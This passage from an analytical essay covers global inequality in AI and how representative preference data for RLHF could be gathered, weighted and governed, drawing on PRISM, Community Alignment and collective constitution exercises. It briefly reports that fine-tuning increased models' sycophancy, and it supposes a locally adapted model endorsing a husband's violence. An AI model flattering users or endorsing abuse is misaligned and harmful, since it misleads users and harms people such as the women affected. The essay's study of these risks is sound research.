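Their own cases also show that foreign developers are not always the obstacle. One Latin American country used a system, built with an academic centre on another continent, to score 3.9 million children for risk. Its headline accuracy score was 0.94 out of 1, but it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned an audit of the system received the report in 2020 and never published it. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, court-ordered examinations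 showed that a facial recognition system for finding fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A court then declared the system unconstitutional. A country can often hold the local user of a system to account even when it cannot make the foreign developer change it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the lack of audits more on funding than on skills. They want development banks and charities to fund AI projects only if the projects are independently evaluated. They write for the Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership on health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect it to pay for valuable services, but warn that it will also create a new form of dependence by tying many of those services to one company's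 model, with no certainty about the price once the subsidy ends.

AI could plausibly make political power more unequal in this way, but the views expressed in a model's answers are not the cause. Even if a California developer's model gave answers that matched Kenyans' views on everything, Kenya would have no more influence over the developer.

### Causes that better preference data would leave in place

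Much of the gap between countries in AI comes from differences in funding, talent, internet access and computing power rather than from how models behave. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which is beyond most governments' research budgets. They also cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. In Africa 37 percent of people are online, compared with 67 percent worldwide. American export controls restrict which countries can buy the most advanced chips, and the best-known cloud companies are American or Chinese. None of this would change if annotators represented the world perfectly. Data workers' pay would not automatically rise either, since it depends on what companies offer.

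An example can separate the effects of ownership from those of training. Suppose a Kenyan company uses an American model in Swahili and pays $1,420 a month for work that would cost $1,000 in English. A better tokeniser would save it up to $420. The other $1,000 would still go to the United States unless the company switched to a national model that ran on Kenyan computers. Paying that $1,000 would still benefit the company if the model saved it $3,000, but the gap between the two countries could still widen, as with data work.

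Forecasts of AI's economic benefits do not separate the effects of biased training from those of capital, skills or the kinds of work people do. One forecast, cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, puts AI's contribution by 2030 at 5.4 percent of Latin America's output and 14.5 percent of North America's.

### A study that could separate the causes

To isolate the share due to training and alignment, researchers would have to change one cause at a time and measure income. They could recruit small businesses in Ethiopia and give each an AI assistant, varying three things at random:

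- **Alignment:** the usual preference data, or data that represents Ethiopians properly.
- **Pre-training:** the usual text and tokeniser, or much more Amharic text and a tokeniser built for it.
- **Access:** the business's existing equipment, or free computers, internet and model use.

This makes eight groups. A ninth would get no assistant, to show how much the others gained. For comparison with a rich country, the study would also include businesses in Canada, some with the usual assistant and some without.

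Suppose that the usual assistant raises profits by 10 percent in Canada and 3 percent in Ethiopia, a gap of 7 points. In Ethiopia, better preference data alone raises the gain to 3.5 percent, more Amharic text alone to 5 percent, and better access alone to 6 percent. Alignment then accounts for half a point, or about 7 percent, of the gap. All three changes together raise the gain to 9 percent, slightly more than the 8.5 percent expected from adding their separate effects, because better Amharic helps a business more when it has a reliable connection. The remaining percentage point of the gap must have other causes, such as schooling or access to loans.

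Small businesses' profits vary so much that an effect of half a percentage point would be very hard to detect. If profit growth has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, a reliable test needs about 160,000 businesses for each version of the preference data. The study could measure or rule out a large effect of alignment, but it could easily miss a small one.

An online shop could test the effect of recommendations more practically by randomly assigning each customer to one of two assistants with the same base model but different preference data. It could then compare what the two groups bought and which countries the sellers and manufacturers were in. This would show directly whether alignment shifts spending between countries, at least for the goods that shop sells.

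Researchers could study pre-training more cheaply by using past changes of tokeniser. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the number of tokens needed for Gujarati fell from 7.7 times the English number to 1.8 times. For Mizo, another Indian language, it fell only from 2.0 to 1.8 times. Researchers could check whether businesses working in Gujarati then took up AI faster, and grew faster, than those working in Mizo. GPT-4o may also have improved more in Gujarati for other reasons, so the result would combine the effects of lower prices and better quality.

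None of these designs fully measures the effect of a whole economy adopting AI. An Ethiopian business with a better assistant may take customers from the business next door, which raises its own profits but not the country's income. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to assign assistants to whole towns and measure the income of everyone there.

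## What representative preference data would require

To test whether better preference data would help Ethiopian businesses, researchers would first need data that represents Ethiopians. Besides hiring more Ethiopian annotators, a developer would have to decide what role annotators should play, how much weight to give each country, which answers to show people, and how to combine their choices.

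### What annotators are for

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne puts OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in this category because the company tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time. A representative pool has no value for this role, because the ideal annotator thinks like the designers.

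Annotators can also supply evidence. A developer needs people with medical knowledge to find out whether a dose of medicine is correct, but it needs a sample of Kenyans, as a pollster would, to find out whether a word offends Kenyans. Questions about harm may need a wide range of people, including some from very small groups, because only people in a particular situation may foresee how an answer could hurt them.

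Lastly, annotators can have authority, like a "mini-legislature" whose decisions count because of who made them. Since nobody elected them, their authority depends on their being a random or representative selection of the population, and on the developer agreeing to follow their decisions. Representation is most directly tied to fairness in this role, because an unrepresentative pool would be unfair even if it gave the same answers as a representative one. Coyne thinks that leaving groups out also wrongs them when annotators serve as evidence of a community's views, but in that role the pool's accuracy matters too.

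Whether annotators are meant to apply a policy or represent a population affects how a developer should word the question. An annotator in Nairobi might give different answers to "Which best fits company policy?", "Would most people find this offensive?" and "Should the system be able to produce this?" The role also affects quality control. Many developers check how often annotators agree with each other, which makes sense if they are all supposed to apply the same policy. But if they represent a population, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. A company that hires people around the world and then drops those who disagree with the majority loses much of the information it hired them to provide.

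Coyne recommends a different procedure for each kind of question. Designers could choose a model's tone, and experts could check its medical advice. A representative panel could decide whether the model should say who won the 2020 American election or decline to answer. A developer therefore needs preference data from a sample of humanity only for questions that depend on what people value or on who has the right to decide.

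### Whom to represent

Coyne writes of "the general population", but for a product that people use in nearly every country, that could mean several different populations. The table shows how many annotators in a pool of 100,000 would come from each of three countries under four rules. The United States has about 347 million people, India 1.46 billion, and Lesotho, a small kingdom in southern Africa, 2.4 million.

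| Rule | United States | India | Lesotho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 4,200 | 17,800 | 29 |
| Every country counts equally | 513 | 513 | 513 |
| Every user counts equally | 7,400 | 15,400 | 25 |
| Only the most affected people count | 420 | 35,600 | 57 |

The row for users relies on Microsoft's estimate that 31.3 percent of working-age Americans use AI, and assumes that the rate in India and Lesotho is 15.4 percent, Microsoft's average for the Global South. The last row is only an illustration. It assumes that the people most affected are those whose first language is one that models handle badly, and that they make up half of humanity, including everyone in India and Lesotho and 5 percent of Americans.

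Counting people equally is the easiest rule to defend for a single worldwide model. It would give India and China together over a third of the pool, while Lesotho's 29 annotators could almost never change a result. Counting countries equally protects small states, but gives someone in Lesotho about 620 times as much influence as someone in India. Equal weight for countries may suit questions about relations between states, on which each country also has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but it is harder to justify for questions about family life or religion.

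Companies might prefer to count users, since those are the people they serve. But if few people in a country use a model because it works badly there, counting users gives that country few annotators, so the model has less chance to improve and the gap can become permanent. Counting the people most affected avoids this problem and is closest to what Zhang and Lu want. However, it requires a definition of "affected", and one based on data work instead of language would produce very different numbers.

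One compromise is to allocate annotators in proportion to the square root of each country's population, as the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed for votes in 1946. India would then have about twice as many annotators as the United States instead of four times as many, and Lesotho would have about a twelfth as many as the United States instead of less than a hundredth.

The choice between these rules matters most if everyone gets the same model. If a model's answers vary by country, the developer mainly needs enough annotators in Lesotho, for example, to learn what people there think. Their share of all annotators matters much less.

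### Finding the people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to collect preferences from a wider range of people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice and rated the answers without guidelines on what made an answer good. The researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and issues that people in their community disagree about.

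Prolific's workers outside Britain and the United States were mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up 33 national studies to balance the regions. They could match participants to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity only in Britain and the United States, where they aimed to recruit 300 people each. These two samples made up about 40 percent of the participants, although the two countries have about 5 percent of the world's people. Everyone in the dataset spoke English, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

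Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta released, covers fewer countries but has more data from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Even the lowest rate was 14 times the maximum of $2 an hour that Kenyan labellers earned for earlier work for OpenAI.

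The researchers also selected 2,215 of the annotators to balance age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. They did not balance education, so graduates could still be over-represented. None of the five countries is in Africa, and none is among the world's poorest. To include people who are offline, a developer would have to send interviewers to their homes, as the World Values Survey does in many countries.

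### Giving people a real choice

Even a perfectly representative sample of people cannot express a preference for an answer they aren't shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, an annotator who wants a religious one can only pick the best secular reply, and the developer does not learn of that preference.

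To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had picked three of the answers to express opposing values and a balanced position, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama. They then placed the people and 21 models on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map.

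People in every country differed widely, but nearly all of the models' English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41 percent of people's scores lay in the area the models covered. The models leaned less strongly toward secular and self-expression values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

The usual way to obtain candidate answers is to run a model several times on the same prompt. On average, only 15 percent of the resulting sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30 percent included one that stressed economic or physical security. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably help. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

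If an annotator with traditional values makes 67 comparisons on such subjects, the first method would offer a traditional answer about 10 times and the second about 40 times. The second method could therefore increase the influence of such annotators as much as recruiting four times as many of them.

The researchers also tested whether models could learn values from the two kinds of data. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o choose the answer closest to a given value. The fine-tuned models beat the original ones only about half the time when trained on the usual candidates, and about 70 to 90 percent of the time when trained on the more varied ones. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these differences, but not that people would like the outcome. The gap between the two kinds of data may help explain why preference tuning on popular datasets barely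 changed models' positions in the study by Bhatia and colleagues, where both answers in a pair usually took the same side.

### Thirteen million comparisons

Extending Community Alignment to the world gives an idea of the scale. With 1,000 annotators in each of 195 countries, and the dataset's median of 67 comparisons per person, the total is

195 × 1,000 × 67 = 13,065,000 comparisons.

About 13.1 million comparisons would be 56 times the size of Community Alignment and about nine times the number that Meta collected itself for Llama 2. At Lambert's figures of one to ten dollars per human comparison, they would cost $13 million to $131 million, not including translation or reaching people who are offline. This is a lot for a university, but at most about an eighth of the $1 billion that a leading model may cost to train by 2027.

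A thousand people is a common size for a national poll because it gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the country is India or Lesotho. Results for small groups within a country would be less precise, since a minority that makes up 5 percent of the population would have 50 annotators and a margin of error of about 14 points. In Tuvalu, which has only about 10,000 people, the project would have to hire a tenth of the population.

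Equal national samples are also an inefficient way to measure world opinion. If the developer weights them by population, the 2,000 annotators from India and China together account for over a third of the result, and most of the others hardly affect it. The 195,000 annotators would then give an estimate about as precise as a simple random sample of 14,000 people. The larger sample is worth paying for only if the developer wants to know what people in each country think.

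The data might at least stay useful for several years. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent, but 92 percent agreed that their earlier description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

Simulating annotators would be much cheaper than recruiting them, but simulations predict individual preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and description of their own values. Overall, the simulated participants ranked four models in nearly the same order as the real ones. But their favourite model matched the real person's only 32 percent of the time when they held their own conversations, and 40 percent when they judged the real person's conversations,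 compared with 25 percent by chance. Real participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time, so human inconsistency explains only part of the mismatch.

Janowicz and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the data needed. Neighbouring places often have similar norms, so a model could use what it has learned about nearby places to estimate what is appropriate in a place with little data. But the model might treat Lesotho, which is completely surrounded by South Africa, as another South African province, a mistake that a national sample is meant to prevent.

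### Correcting an unbalanced pool

Once the data exists, a developer can adjust how much each annotator counts. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) borrows sortition from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lottery while making sure that the group resembles the population.

Suppose that a pool of 1,000 annotators includes only 50 people over 65, although they make up a fifth of the population. A representative panel of 100 needs 20 of them, so each has a 40 percent chance of selection. The 950 younger people compete for 80 places, a chance of about 8.4 percent each. A developer can train only on the panel's judgements, or keep everyone's and weight each person by their chance of selection. In the second case each older annotator counts nearly five times as much as a younger one. The quantity that training tries to minimise is

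weighted error = (1 ÷ k) × sum over all annotators of (πᵢ × Lᵢ)

where k is the size of the panel, πᵢ is person i's chance of selection, and Lᵢ is the model's average error on that person's comparisons. Averaging each person's comparisons first means that someone who makes 100 of them has no more influence than someone who makes ten. Sana and colleagues prove that this weighted error equals the average error over all the panels the lottery could draw.

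They tried both versions on PRISM, with quotas based on American adults' ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel they could form from 1,394 people had 145 members. They fine-tuned small Llama models and had GPT-5.2 rank the answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write.

The model trained on the panel's judgements beat the baseline, which was trained on everyone's unweighted judgements, 61.8 percent of the time. The model trained on weighted judgements beat the baseline only 52.0 percent of the time. If representativeness were the main cause of the panel's success, weighting should have worked about as well, because it represents the average panel. The main test used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. Training also went through the panel's smaller dataset about 20 times, compared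 with twice for the full dataset. With shorter training, the panel model still came first, but by a smaller margin. The 52.0 percent result is therefore the better guide to what weighting can do, and it is a small gain.

The panel also did not represent Americans in the ordinary sense, since only 56 of its 145 members were recruited in the United States. It had roughly the right proportions of age groups and religions, but many of the people filling those quotas were from Britain or other countries, and a Catholic from Mexico, for example, may have different politics from an American Catholic.

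A developer could use the same method with quotas for countries, but weighting cannot supply opinions that the pool lacks. If a pool contains one person from Chad, the method can give that person the weight of a whole country, even on views that hardly anyone else in Chad holds. The method also leaves the base model's lean in place when the weighted judges are evenly split, so representative preference data would not necessarily produce a representative model.

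### One model or many

The developer must also choose between one model for everyone, several models, and one that adapts to its user. In the earlier example, one group prefers an answer 90 percent of the time and the other prefers it 20 percent of the time. A single model strongly tuned on an equal pool of their preferences gave them the answer they wanted 69 and 36 percent of the time. A rule that protects the worse-off group would make the model give each answer half the time, satisfying each group 50 percent of the time. Separate models would satisfy them about 90 and 80 percent of the time.

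Separate models look much better in this example because the groups disagree so strongly. Kirk and colleagues tested the choice with 530 real people, who talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The first was Meta's standard version, with no extra training. The second was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together. The third also learned a short string of numbers for each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth was given written instructions describing the participant.

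| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | |
| Instructed with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the varied pool produced most of the improvement, and personalisation added only a little. This is encouraging for a developer who wants a single model. But the participants all spoke English, and the typical PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, which is little data for learning one person's taste. The experiment measured which conversations people liked, so it cannot show whether the pooled model represented their views on religion or politics.

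People preferred the two fine-tuned versions partly because they wrote longer answers. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that someone would choose an answer by 1.57. Adjusting for length shrank the pooled version's advantage considerably, but the personalised version kept a significant lead over the standard one. Fine-tuning also increased the models' sycophancy, or tendency to agree and flatter too readily, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Representative data can therefore teach a model habits that people everywhere reward at first but that may not be good for them.

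Janowicz and colleagues list three other ways, proposed by earlier researchers, for a single model to vary its answers. The model can present all the reasonable answers, follow a perspective that the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in some reference population would. Presenting all the reasonable answers suits a question about the ethics of euthanasia, but it makes the reply very long when the question is about medicine laws that differ between American states.

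People seem to prefer telling an AI what they want over having it guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum, run with Stanford University's help, in which 503 people in India and the United States favoured AI agents adapted to their culture. They wanted to tell the agent their preferences rather than have it infer them from their location or language. Kirk and colleagues found the same preference, with participants rating the acceptability of methods based on people's own statements and ratings at an average of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

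### Public input into written rules

Developers that rely on AI feedback can seek representation in their written principles instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a test model that Anthropic trained on 75 principles. A representative sample of Americans helped write these principles by contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The model showed less bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own constitution, and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

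OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covers more countries. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and South Africa. About a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times its share of the world's population. All participants had to be able to read English. They ranked answers to sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

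The 80 percent agreement rate is weaker support for the Model Spec than it looks. Participants never reviewed the document, and the model that applied it had been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. The average also doesn't show whether Kenyans agreed as often as Americans.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that came out of the exercise, postponed others and rejected the rest after an internal review. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The announcement describes changes to the document but no test of whether a released model behaved differently afterwards. OpenAI could test this by showing the same participants answers from models trained before and after the changes.

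Meta's forums have reached further into the Global South. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in the October 2024 forum. The 2025 forum produced clear recommendations, such as having agents ask for a user's approval before acting, but Meta does not report changing any product as a result.

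In 2026 companies mostly promised more consultation. OpenAI wrote in March that it was investing in methods like its 2025 survey. Anthropic employees led the writing of the company's current constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks outside reviewers for their contributions and states that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic has since begun conversations with people from religious and other traditions, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution, Claude's training and the behaviours it tests. These conversations may bring in ideas that a survey would miss, but the people invited do not represent a population and have no vote.

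The clearest case of organised public input reaching a deployed model is therefore the one principle from the American exercise that Anthropic adopted in later models. According to an article in Lawfare, developers still design their systems around the "preferences, views, and expertise of a handful of employees".

### Minorities within countries

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, each of the four combinations of values on the map had substantial support in all five countries. A model that matched the average Indian would still misrepresent hundreds of millions of Indians. Coyne calls it "majoritarian collapse" when training ignores a minority's preferences where they ought to count, for instance because the developer treats unusual answers as errors.

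Developers can reduce this problem by asking several people about the same prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. If a tenth of a population holds a view, a random group of ten has a 65 percent chance of including someone who holds it. The developer can then keep the disagreement in the data or, as in one method Coyne discusses, give extra weight to the group that the model serves worst.

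Someone still has to decide which groups to represent. Weighting by religion may protect India's Muslims without helping a particular caste or language group, and each further division leaves fewer annotators per group. Recording these details could also endanger annotators in a country that persecutes a religious or sexual minority, if a dataset linking their identities to their opinions leaked.

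### Who has the last word

Png's paradox of participation applies to all these exercises because a company can consult thousands of people and still make every decision itself. Peter and Devlin place projects such as PRISM and the American constitution experiment at the consultative end of participation. They would rather give particular communities control over models for particular uses, such as a chatbot that advises voters. Open-weight models make this possible for groups with the money and skill to train them, but many poor communities lack these resources. Peter and Devlin accept that better alignment cannot replace wider social change.

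Consultation can also make matters worse if it obscures who is responsible. In what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", a company can present its annotators as representatives of the public, overrule them when it likes, and still blame the public for harmful answers.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping a veto. OpenAI points out that its participants judged individual answers and could not see some risks, such as the use of permissive rules for mass manipulation. A veto would be easier to accept if the company announced in advance how much support a proposal needed and explained each refusal, but these commitments would still be voluntary. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient. It cites OpenAI, which insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy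 AI, then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. A contract or a law could bind a company more firmly, but a small country has little power to obtain either.

### When local opinion supports abuse

Giving people more control creates the opposite danger, that a model will reproduce harmful views common among them. A model that copied the mix of opinion in Tajikistan would fail to reject wife-beating outright 77 percent of the time. No published test appears to have found a locally adapted model endorsing abuse, but a developer that treated majority opinion as the standard for every question would be training its model to do so.

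Letting users set their own preferences doesn't remove the danger. A husband who asks for traditional advice could get a model that supports his violence, especially if fine-tuning has made it more likely to agree with users. The woman he harms may never use the model, in which case neither a sample of users nor his settings would reflect her preferences. This is the best argument for counting the preferences of the people most affected.

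A developer could let representative local panels decide matters such as how to discuss religion or address older people, while a fixed rule forbids advice that helps someone commit violence. The regional human rights charters give such a rule some support outside the West. But the boundary between local choice and fixed rules is disputed, because one government may regard criticism of religion as free expression and another as an attack on believers. If the developer draws the boundary alone, its staff decide how much influence the representative data can have. If it asks a worldwide panel, it has to choose again between counting people, countries, users and those most affected.
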